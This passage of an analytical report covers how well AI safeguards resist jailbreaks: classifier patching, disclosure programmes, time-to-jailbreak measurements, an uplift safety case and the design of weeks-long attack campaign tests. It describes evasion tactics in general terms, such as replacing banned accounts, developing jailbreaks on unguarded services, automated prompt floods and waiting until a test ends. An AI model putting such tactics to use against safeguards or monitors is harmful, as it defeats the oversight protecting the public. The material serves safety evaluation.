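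The difference between the two factors matters when an attacker keeps trying. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time before the update. A 240-fold reduction lowers that to 0.25% per attempt, which gives a 6% chance of at least one success in 25 independent attempts. A 15-fold reduction lowers it to 4%, which gives a 64% chance. Both chances would be lower with real requests, which vary in difficulty, but the update still hinders an attacker much less if they can switch to an unfamiliar variant.

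In another approach, a language model wrote text-matching rules. This also reduced familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15 after one example, but its results worsened much more on the variants, probably because such rules depend on exact wording. A company that tested only repeats of the reported attack could therefore mistake a narrow fix for a broad one.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer has reached the user. This is realistic when a slow but accurate monitor checks answers later, but the first attackers still get what they asked for, and any jailbreak the monitor misses keeps working. They also fixed the jailbreak variants in advance, so nobody adapted an attack to the retrained classifier.

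### Reporting and repairing jailbreaks

Companies also learn of jailbreaks from outside researchers, but this route is unreliable. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties that pay for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants need the company's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes.

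A jailbreak report can go unanswered for months. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. When the article appeared ten months later, he had received only an automated reply. The company may have acted without telling him, but he had no way to find out.

Secrecy agreements have a legitimate purpose, because publishing a jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the agreements have no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If not, the jailbreak keeps working on that model after the first company fixes its own. The attackers described above switched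 to other models when one refused them.

Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open but offers no payment. Anyone can submit a report without a secrecy agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure led Anthropic to open the channel, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities within days of its launch. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988.

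Little is still known about how long companies take to fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They want an independent organisation to publish the time to fix for each model, but give no figures themselves. Anthropic's patch for a technique reported against Fable 5 shows that a fix can work well, but not how long fixes usually take.

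Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks. It says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a defender can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this reply for classifiers, which a company can retrain separately from the underlying model. Google's point is stronger for the model itself, which would still give harmful answers if an attack got past the classifier.

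Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in this debate. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and has submitted jailbreaks himself. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. Readers can easily check their account of which programmes exist, but their claim that companies understate the severity of jailbreaks rests mainly on their own experience and an argument about incentives.

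### When time helps each side

Whether a fast repair helps depends on how many people use the jailbreak. Suppose attackers use it successfully n times a day, the defender has a chance d of noticing each use, and a fix takes T days from the first time the defender notices. The expected number of successful uses before the fix is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{1}{d} + nT$$

Suppose a public jailbreak is used successfully 1,000 times a day, the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each use, and a repair takes three days. N is then about 3,100, with about 100 uses before the defender notices the jailbreak and 3,000 during the repair. Cutting the repair to one day would prevent 2,000 uses, while raising the chance of noticing each use to 10% would prevent only about 90.

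The result is different for an attacker who keeps the same jailbreak private and needs just five answers. The defender has a 95% chance of missing all five uses, and the speed of repair makes almost no difference. To have an even chance of noticing the attacker in time, the defender would need to detect about 13% of individual uses.

Defenders gain the most over time when many attackers share a method, defenders can see some of the successful attacks, and one update also blocks the variants. The public jailbreaks of 2023 met these conditions well. Sharing them spread the attacks but also gave defenders examples to learn from. Each fix makes the jailbreak less useful to everyone who has it, and the defender's advantage grows if experts need more hours to find each replacement.

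This advantage shrinks when attackers can quickly produce new variants. One Russian-speaking espionage group described by Anthropic used AI agents to check whether antivirus products had detected its malware, then modify and rebuild it until it went undetected. The closest case involving attacks on Claude's own safeguards is the experiment with 12,000 requests. A similar loop aimed at an AI model's safeguards could produce new jailbreaks faster than a company can retrain its classifiers. To slow it down, the company would have to limit the attacker's feedback or make new accounts harder to get, as well as patch faster.

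Time helps the defender least when the attacker needs to succeed only once, because neither a patch nor a ban can take back an answer the model has already given. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant's design work with Claude. By then, the intelligence service was running the platform on its own computers with a local AI model, so the ban did not affect it.

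## Can a test measure the effort an attacker needs?

If a skilled attacker can eventually break every system, a success rate measured without a time limit would be 100% for all of them, so it couldn't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. Measuring the effort each attack takes would show the difference, because almost anyone can manage a ten-minute jailbreak, while one that takes an expert several weeks will put most people off.

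*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that ordinary success rates count an attack the same whether it works on the first query or the last one allowed, and proposes a score that falls with each extra query. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures effort in computation. Feng and colleagues suggest inverting their formula to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. If an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts, reaching 90% would take about 1,600 attempts if its exponent is 1/2, and about 25,600 if it is 1/4. These measures suit automated attacks, while the effort of human attackers is usually measured in time.

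### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. AISI therefore compares systems by how long an expert takes to find one. The first row of the table comes from that report, and the others come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team (Davies, 2025).

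| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The widely quoted 40-fold improvement comes from the first row. The UK government described it as a change "between model generations", but AISI names neither model, so some of the difference may be between companies rather than generations.

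AISI attributes the gains mainly to companies' spending on defences. In a public contest it ran with Gray Swan, models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. Companies have concentrated on preventing biological misuse, and AISI saw much less progress on other subjects. It also saw little progress on open-weight models, whose users can remove the refusal training and switch off any classifiers.

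According to OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks for agents. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The earlier seven-hour result was for biology, so the six-hour result for cybersecurity doesn't mean that safeguards had weakened.

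Companies have described the robustness of later models in other terms. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 calls breaking its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a working jailbreak.

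### What an expert hour leaves out

Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric", and one reason is that it depends on what attackers already know. The ten-minute attack in the first row used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour attack had to be new. The 40-fold ratio therefore compares the time to reuse an old idea with the time to invent one, and leaves out the hours somebody else had spent finding the known weakness. The second model still showed real progress, since AISI needed a new attack for it. But if that attack became public, others might be able to jailbreak the model within minutes until its developer patched it.

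The effort needed also depends on the attacker's skill. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the non-profit FAR.AI, gives some idea of how much experience helps. The researchers randomly combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 attacks. One experienced red-teamer then built another 500 from the same techniques. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains.

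| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On Gemini, 46% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 2% of the random ones. The expert built the attacks without tuning them to any one model, so this difference comes from general experience of what tends to work. The result of a test that uses one tester may therefore depend as much on that tester's skill as on the strength of the safeguard.

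The study reports costs in dollars because a program did the searching. These costs are the fees for using the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They also depend on how the attacker searches. An attacker could try each candidate on eight requests and run the full test of about 100 only on the promising ones. Timm and colleagues estimated that this would cost 5 to 11 times less than running the full test on every candidate.

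The estimated cost of an attack also depends on what is counted. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the study, gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, its weakest domain. The full study includes a second estimate of $206, which accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works. Under this estimate, cybersecurity is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The overall ranking of the models was the same under both methods, so the study is better evidence about which model is weaker than about how much an attack costs.

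The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, calculated with the rule of three from the number of failed attacks. Twice as many failures against the same models would have given a limit about twice as high. The limit applies only to attacks fixed in advance, because Timm and colleagues left out adaptive ones.

The effort behind an automated attack is also hard to measure in expert hours. AISI's attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers took months to develop, but anyone who obtained a copy would need little time and a few hundred dollars to run it. AISI's red team often combines automation with expert work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a model that refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture but gave a recipe after the team sent it thousands of automated prompts.

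The published times also don't account for bans. AISI doesn't say whether its testers could lose their accounts during the timed tests, and they couldn't lose them in its automated attack on OpenAI's classifier. An attacker who had to replace several banned accounts might need much longer than seven hours.

### From hours to risk

Whether seven hours is enough depends on who is attacking and how much time they are willing to spend. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to work this out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is for an imaginary developer who wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm. Davies is a co-author.

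The attackers in this safety case are novices with little experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. An attempt to cause large-scale harm counts only if they spend more than two weeks on it. The safety case does not cover experienced criminals or governments. Such a novice could afford even the $14,000 limit for the strongest models in the FAR.AI study, but would also need the software.

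The developer begins with a set of harmful requests, chosen by experts on the threat to cover each stage of an attack in the proportions a real attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see these requests, so it can't prepare for them specifically.

A red team then tries to get the model to answer the requests. Its members may reword a request, split it up, combine parts of several answers, and take the requests in any order. They may also search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them. A grader scores each result from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards.

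For each red-team member, this produces an evasion-cost curve, which plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. If someone finds a universal jailbreak after 10 hours, their curve stays flat until then and climbs steeply afterwards. The curve climbs slowly throughout for someone who needs a new trick for every request. A single success rate would not distinguish the two if both fulfilled 50 requests in 50 hours, but the one with the universal jailbreak would be far better placed to fulfil another 50.

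The developer measures the effect of bans separately, so that bans don't cut the main red team's work short. The team's members keep their accounts, but the developer tells them whenever they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their time. The penalty is based on how long a second red team takes to get past identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust this figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

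The test needs a similar correction for patches. The imaginary developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. In that time, a tester with a universal jailbreak could get answers to the whole set of requests, whereas a real novice might use only three answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards during the test after every three fulfilled requests. Without this rule, the test would make daily patches look almost useless.

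The uplift model turns these times into an estimate of risk. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends t hours on it, and f_T(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend. With a attempts per year and damage D from each success, the yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates this once with p_none, the success curve when the assistant is not available, and once with p_post, the curve when it is available with safeguards. The difference between the two risks is the uplift. (The equation printed for the first case contains the curve for an assistant without safeguards, evidently by mistake.)

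Nobody can observe p_post directly. Clymer and colleagues derive it from p_pre, the success curve for an assistant without safeguards:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many the attacker makes per hour when nothing blocks them, and E(r) is the time the safeguards add, which comes from the evasion-cost curves. The attacker makes the same progress as without safeguards but takes longer. If an attacker has a 5% chance of success after 200 hours with an unguarded assistant, and the safeguards add 30 hours, the attacker needs 230 hours for the same 5%.

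Testing continues after release, because far more people can then look for jailbreaks and share them. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary. In their example simulation, all safeguards suddenly fail, and the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attempts take a long time to complete.

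### A worked example

Suppose a red-team member needs 10 hours to find a universal jailbreak and would have been banned four times in that time. The second red team finds that replacing an account takes 5 hours. The total effort for an attacker is then 10 + 4 × 5 = 30 hours.

Suppose 100 people attempt an attack each year. Each has a 1% chance of success alone and a 5% chance with the assistant's help. Experts guess that 50 of them would spend 10 hours to get that help, and 20 would spend 30 hours. The others go ahead without it.

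| Situation | Hours needed to get help | Attackers who get help | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Not applicable | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Safeguards without bans | 10 | 50 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Safeguards with bans | 30 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

In this example, the safeguards remove 80% of the uplift, and bans account for a large part of that. A test without bans would have put the remaining uplift at 2.0 successes a year instead of 0.8.

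This simplified version of the model counts the people who would spend 30 hours on just the jailbreak. In the full model, those hours are added to the time the rest of the attack takes, so they can matter much less. If 40 of the 100 people would spend 200 hours on an attack and 35 would spend 230, the safeguards stop only five of the 40. Experts should therefore estimate how long people would spend on the whole attack.

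### Guessing how long attackers would persist

The share of attackers who would spend 30 hours is the least certain number in the example, because it comes from expert judgement. Few novices ever attempt large-scale harm, so there is little experience to check that judgement against. If 40 people would spend that long, instead of 20, the uplift would double to 1.6 successes a year.

Estimates of how many attackers would persist become even less certain as safeguards improve. Suppose everyone agrees that half of attackers would spend at least 10 hours. If the share halves with every further 10 hours, 12.5% would spend at least 30 hours and 0.1% at least 100. If it falls more slowly, as 10/(10 + t), where t is the number of hours, 25% would spend at least 30 hours and 9% at least 100. The two estimates differ by a factor of two at 30 hours and by a factor of about 90 at 100 hours. Estimates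 for the strongest safeguards depend on guesses about the most determined attackers, whom experts probably understand least.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally still better than no model. That is reasonable if the developer publishes a range of results, because a developer who picked one willingness curve could make almost any safeguard look sufficient.

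### When safeguards affect one another

The example adds 10 hours of searching to 20 hours of replacing accounts, as if neither affected the other. But OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse more when an account looks risky, so a search that takes 10 hours on clean accounts might take 15 on flagged ones. OpenAI can restrict an account without banning it, according to its GPT-5.5 card, and the ban penalty wouldn't include the effect of a restriction. The calculation also leaves out attackers' fear of the police, although the imaginary developer reports serious cases to them.

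Other interactions make the total too high. An attacker who has learned to open one account can probably open the next more quickly, and someone who buys access through a reseller may lose little time to a ban. An attacker could also develop the jailbreak through a service that doesn't ban users and send only the finished version to the guarded one. That would reduce the 20 hours for bans to almost nothing.

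Averages can mislead even if the times add up. Suppose half of attackers avoid bans and need 10 hours, while the other half suffer eight bans and need 50. The average is still 30 hours. But if 50% of people would spend 10 hours and 8% would spend 50, then 29 of the 100 attackers would get help, instead of the 20 estimated from the average. The developer therefore needs to keep the spread of times from the red team's curves. It also needs to test at least some attackers with real bans to see whether the sum is about right.

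### Is the red team as able as the attackers?

The argument also needs red-team members who are better at jailbreaking than the average novice. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards, paying them bonuses for success and replacing those who do much worse than the others. Contractors shouldn't own shares in the company, because they might prefer not to find problems that would delay a release.

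Such a team probably tests a safeguard harder than one novice would, but a large group of users would test it much harder than the team. Suppose a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours of searching to find on average, and each hour has the same chance of success. A red team of ten people working 20 hours each would have an 18% chance of finding it. If 1,000 users each tried for one hour, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them found it. That user could then post it online, even if most of the group were neither dangerous nor skilled.

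### One person finds it, many use it

If someone in the example posts the jailbreak and it works without triggering bans, the other attackers no longer need 30 hours. All 100 could get help, and the uplift would return to 4.0 successes a year. The uplift model treats attempts as independent, which they are not if attackers share methods.

The imaginary developer tries to deal with this by having its red team watch social media and black markets, and by buying any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice might pay. This helps with openly advertised jailbreaks, but one that circulates in a private group could reach many attackers while the developer's estimate stayed at 30 hours.

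A draft severity scale from Anthropic scores the two kinds of effort separately, rating how easily an attacker can obtain a jailbreak and how much work it takes to turn it into an attack. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets 0 for ease of obtaining it. Once it is public, it gets the highest score. The rating can therefore change overnight, even though the model and the hours spent finding the jailbreak stay the same.

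The result then depends heavily on the month allowed for a response. In the worst case, where every attacker benefits at once, each month with a public jailbreak adds about 0.27 expected successes to the example. Ten months, which is how long Barton-Cooper's report to xAI had gone without a proper reply, would add about 2.7. As the GPT-5.5 case shows, outside testers may also be unable to confirm that a change to the safeguards worked, even when the developer makes it promptly.

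The three-month delay in the simulation is somewhat reassuring, but only for slow attacks. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers or make them start sooner. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too long if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, and they leave such attacks as an open problem.

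## What would a test lasting weeks have to contain?

A test can measure the combined effect of jailbreaks, bans and patches by using the campaign as its unit: one attacker pursuing one goal for weeks against a service with all its safeguards switched on. Separate estimates for each can't show how they affect one another. Published tests already contain most of the parts a campaign test needs, but seldom together.

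### The attacker, the defender and everyone else

The attacker needs a goal that can be checked and the ability to reach it. An attacker that slips past every monitor but achieves nothing would make a safeguard look worse than it is. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* confirmed that its attacker was capable before testing any defence. A weak open-weight model solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it secretly divided the work among copies of GPT-5.2.

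The attacker also needs memory that lasts between sessions, several accounts, and a budget of hours, money and replacement accounts. Without a budget, the result would depend mostly on how long the testers were willing to keep trying.

The defender keeps logs, bans accounts and patches weaknesses under rules that the testers write down beforehand. These rules specify, for example, who reviews flags, how quickly they do so, and how many flags lead to a ban. The rules must also limit how many harmless users the defender may block, because otherwise it could stop every attack by banning everyone.

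Each session has to start from the state where the last one ended, including the account's flags and the AI system's memory. Memory has to carry over because poisoned text can take effect several sessions after an attacker plants it. Testers should save a copy of the whole state every day so that they can restart the test from any day.

Harmless traffic has to be realistic in amount and kind. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* mixed attacks with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, and its monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew very large. A real service might have 10,000 harmless users for every attacker. Azarafrooz counts false alarms separately for harmless work that resembles an attack, which keeps a large amount of easy traffic from hiding errors on the difficult cases. The harmless users also have to return for weeks, because otherwise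 a monitor could identify the attackers just by the fact that they come back.

Finally, the test needs to account for the passage of time, including days on which the attacker does nothing, the delay before a reviewer reads a flag, and the time a patch takes to reach users. If somebody publishes a new jailbreak on day 12, the attacker should be free to use it from then on.

### What to record

Four of the outcomes are times or amounts within a campaign.

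| Outcome | Counting starts | Counting stops | If the end never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first success | At the attacker's first prompt | When the attacker achieves the goal | Record what ended the campaign instead |
| Time to detection | At the first harmful step | When the defender identifies the attack | Record the campaign as undetected |
| Harm before containment | At the first success | When the defender blocks the method or the attacker's last account | Count all harm to the last day and mark it as uncontained |
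| Time to success after a patch | When the patch takes effect | When the attacker achieves the goal again | Record how long the patch held |

The fifth outcome is the share of harmless users who lose access or get wrongly refused. Testers should count users as well as requests, since errors add up for people who use the service heavily.

The last column matters because averages can hide failures. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* measures time to detection in attacker turns and records a missed campaign's time as the full length of the attack. A campaign caught on its last turn therefore scores about the same as one that was never caught, so readers also need the share of campaigns missed. The paper counts a campaign as caught if the monitor blocks any harmful request, even a late one. Azarafrooz's stricter rule counts a detection only if it comes before the step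 that does the harm.

An average can also leave out unsuccessful attacks. *AgentRedBench* (2026) gave an attacker program up to five attempts at each of 215 scenarios on eight models, and reports an average of 1.67 attempts to first success, with a median of 1. These figures cover only the 1,017 attacks that succeeded, out of 1,720. If each of the roughly 700 others would have needed at least six attempts, the average over all 1,720 is at least 3.4 and the median at least 3.

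A survival curve avoids this problem by plotting the share of campaigns in which the attacker has not yet succeeded at each point. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) draws such curves for simulated attacks on a computer network, with 50 runs of 100 steps each. Against an ordinary attacker, the original defender had a 95% chance of holding out for more than 15 steps, compared with 11 for two redesigned defenders. Against a stealthier attacker, one of the redesigned defenders did best, with 18 steps compared with 13 for the others. A campaign test would therefore need more than one kind of attacker to rank defences.

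### A hypothetical test of 20 campaigns

In an invented example, a company runs 20 attack campaigns of up to 28 days against its own service. Each attacker has three accounts and stops at the first success. Together they send 12,000 prompts. Six attackers succeed, nine lose their last account before succeeding, and five are still trying on day 28.

The success rate is 0.05% per prompt (6/12,000) and 30% per campaign (6/20). Both are correct, but only the rate per campaign measures how often someone who sets out to misuse the service succeeds. The rate per prompt also depends on how much harmless conversation the attackers mix in. If they had sent twice as many prompts to disguise themselves and still succeeded six times, the rate per prompt would have halved without any improvement in the safeguards.

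Twenty campaigns are few, so the 30% is uncertain. The exact 95% interval consists of the success rates that are reasonably compatible with six successes in 20. Its lower end p_L and upper end p_U solve

$$\sum_{i=6}^{20}\binom{20}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{20-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{6}\binom{20}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{20-i}=0.025$$

which gives about 12% and 54%. The service might stop nearly nine attackers in ten or fewer than half. The 12,000 prompts don't help much, because the same method applied to prompts gives an interval from 0.02% to 0.11%, which is at least as wide in proportion.

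How the company treats the nine bans also changes the result. Suppose the campaigns ended as follows.

| Week | Running at start | Successes | Bans | Running at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

An analyst might treat the banned attackers as missing data, like patients who move away during a medical trial. The usual method for missing data, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the share of attackers who failed each week among those still running:

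$$1-\frac{18}{20}\cdot\frac{12}{14}\cdot\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{6}{7}\approx 41\%$$

This assumes that each week's bans came after its successes. Leaving the banned attackers out altogether would give 6/11, or 55%.

Both figures are too high, because a banned attacker hasn't gone missing. A patient who moves away may still fall ill later, unseen by the doctors. An attacker who has lost every account can't succeed within the test, and preventing success is what the ban was for. Statisticians call an event of this kind a competing outcome. The right calculation multiplies each week's success rate by the share of all campaigns still running at the start of that week:

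$$1\cdot\frac{2}{20}+0.7\cdot\frac{2}{14}+0.45\cdot\frac{1}{9}+0.35\cdot\frac{1}{7}=30\%$$

The 41% is an estimate of how often attackers would succeed if the company stopped banning them. It holds only if the banned attackers were otherwise like the rest, and they may not be, because careless attackers probably draw more flags and those who try hardest may too.

The five attackers still trying on day 28 count as failures when estimating the chance of success within 28 days. But their outcomes are missing data when estimating the chance of success within 60 days, which could be anywhere from 30% to 55%.

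The result also depends on the limit of three accounts per attacker. With ten accounts each, some of the nine banned attackers might have succeeded, so the company should publish the limit next to the 30% figure.

To measure how often attackers succeed after a patch, the company would let the six successful attackers continue. If two of the six succeeded again, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 4% to 78%.

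### Why recorded campaigns cannot be replayed

If the company reuses the 20 campaigns it paid for by sending the recorded prompts to its next version, it won't see how an attacker would adapt to that version, because each prompt depended on the old version's replies. Suppose the attacker wrote prompt 31 because the service refused prompt 30. If the new version answers prompt 30, a real attacker would do something else next. The recording also can't show how an attacker would react if the new version imposed a ban that the old one didn't.

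Online learning, the mathematical study of programs that make repeated choices and learn from the results, has terms for this difference. In each round a player chooses an action and suffers a loss that an adversary controls. Here the player is the defender, an action is a setting of the safeguards, and the loss is the harm done that day. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the loss in round t as

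$$f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where x_1 to x_t are all the player's actions so far. An oblivious adversary ignores the past, so f_t depends only on the current action x_t. An adaptive adversary can use the entire history. A recorded campaign turns an adaptive attacker into an oblivious one, because the next prompt is the same whatever the defender has done.

The distinction also changes how to judge a defence in hindsight. The standard measure, called regret, compares the player's total loss with the loss from a fixed alternative action y:

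$$\max_y\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right]$$

The capital X's are the actions the player actually took. In the second term, the alternative y replaces only the current action, and the adversary still reacts to the old history. Arora and colleagues point out that this situation could never occur. They propose policy regret, which compares the actual loss with the loss from playing y in every round, while the adversary reacts to that:

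$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right]-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

Regret and policy regret are equal for an oblivious adversary but can differ greatly for an adaptive one. Suppose a service can explain its refusals in detail or refuse briefly. On day 1 it explains in detail, and the attacker learns from this how to get through on each of the next 27 days, whatever the service does later. If the attacker's prompts are held fixed, a brief refusal would have changed nothing on any day, so the regret is 0. But if the service had refused briefly from the start, it would have suffered no harm, so the policy regret is 27. Replaying the recorded attack against the brief version would not show this benefit, because the recorded prompts already contain what the attacker learned on day 1.

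Arora and colleagues used an adversary much like this one to prove that no strategy can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Any strategy chooses some first action with a probability above zero. An adversary with unlimited memory can impose a loss in every later round if the player chose that action, and no loss otherwise. The player's expected policy regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so playing longer doesn't help. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all attackers, including those who never forget a defender's first mistake, but it doesn't imply that every real attacker is unbeatable.

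A guarantee is possible if the adversary remembers only the last m rounds. The player can then repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds and learn from the block's average loss. Losses early in a block may still reflect older actions, but later ones depend only on the current action. With a fixed set of actions, policy regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T rounds. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

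This suggests that testers running a campaign test should keep one defence policy in place for longer than the attackers remember, and start each campaign with an attacker who has never faced that defence. The result then applies to attackers whose experience of the service goes back at most 28 days, but not to a group that has studied it for two years.

Some researchers have tried to make recorded attacks adapt. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes an experiment in which a model edited stored attacks to get them past a monitor, with up to five attempts and feedback after each. At most 5 of 40 attacks got through while staying harmful, and attempts after the second round achieved nothing. This is weak evidence about live attackers because, as the paper acknowledges, the editor could change the recorded text but not the actions the agent had already taken.

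Testers can save the attacker's method instead of its prompts. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) presents a guard for agents that use stored procedures. After finishing the guard, its developers ran the original attack program again with the same budget and three rounds of revision. Attacks on private data succeeded 8.3% of the time, down from 43.3% with no guard, but attacks in the most resistant category still succeeded 43.3% of the time, down from 53.3%. Saved copies of the whole test would allow a closer comparison, but only for automated attackers, because a human would remember the first run. Testers could restore the attacker's memory and the service's state from day 14, then continue once with the old defence and once with the new one.

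### Attackers who wait until the test is over

However long a test lasts, an attacker can behave harmlessly until it ends. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, compares this with cars whose software cut emissions only during official tests. Suppose a system that passes its test then runs H episodes without inspection. If a system under no attack passes with probability at least 1 − γ, a waiting attacker can cause at least

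$$H\,(v-p)(1-\gamma)$$

additional failures on average, where v is the failure rate under attack and p the rate without one. With 100 uninspected episodes, rates of 50% and 1%, and a 95% chance of passing, that is about 47 failures. A stricter test doesn't reduce this number unless it also fails more systems that nobody is attacking.

The attacker doesn't need to know when the test ends. In one of Singh's experiments, a language model controlled the attack and saw only unreliable hints about whether a test was still running. On average, it put the chance that the test was over at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. When the hints were random, its estimates were 14% and 49%. In a separate experiment with AgentDojo's simulated bank, attacks that began after the test caused about two extra violations in every four tasks.

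Continued monitoring helps. When Singh kept running a monitor that could permanently withdraw the system's approval, violations fell from 12 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, against an attacker that knew the monitor's rule and current reading. Part of this reduction had a drawback, because a system without approval also completes fewer tasks. The experiments concern attackers who can interfere with an agent's inputs, but the same limit applies to someone who plans to misuse a chatbot and never takes part in the test. A 28-day test can support a decision to release a model, but the company would have to keep recording the same outcomes afterward.

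### Cost, comparability and speed

Labour would probably be the largest cost. If each of the 20 hypothetical attackers is one person working full time for four weeks, the test takes about 3,200 hours of work. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either way would take around 80 campaigns.

Comparing two services is even harder. Suppose attackers succeed in 6 of 20 campaigns against one service and in 3 of 20 against another. Even if the services were equally strong, nine successes across the 40 campaigns would split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. Testers would need roughly 120 campaigns per service, or about 38,000 hours in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 15%.

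Campaigns may also depend on one another. If five people run four campaigns each, a skilled person may succeed in all four. With a correlation of 0.3 between campaigns by the same person, 20 campaigns provide about as much information as 20/(1 + 3 × 0.3), or 10.5, independent ones. A patch made in response to one attacker can also stop the others. Giving each campaign its own copy of the service would prevent this, but it would also disable any monitor that compares users. A test of such a monitor needs many attackers on one service, and the whole group then counts as a single unit.

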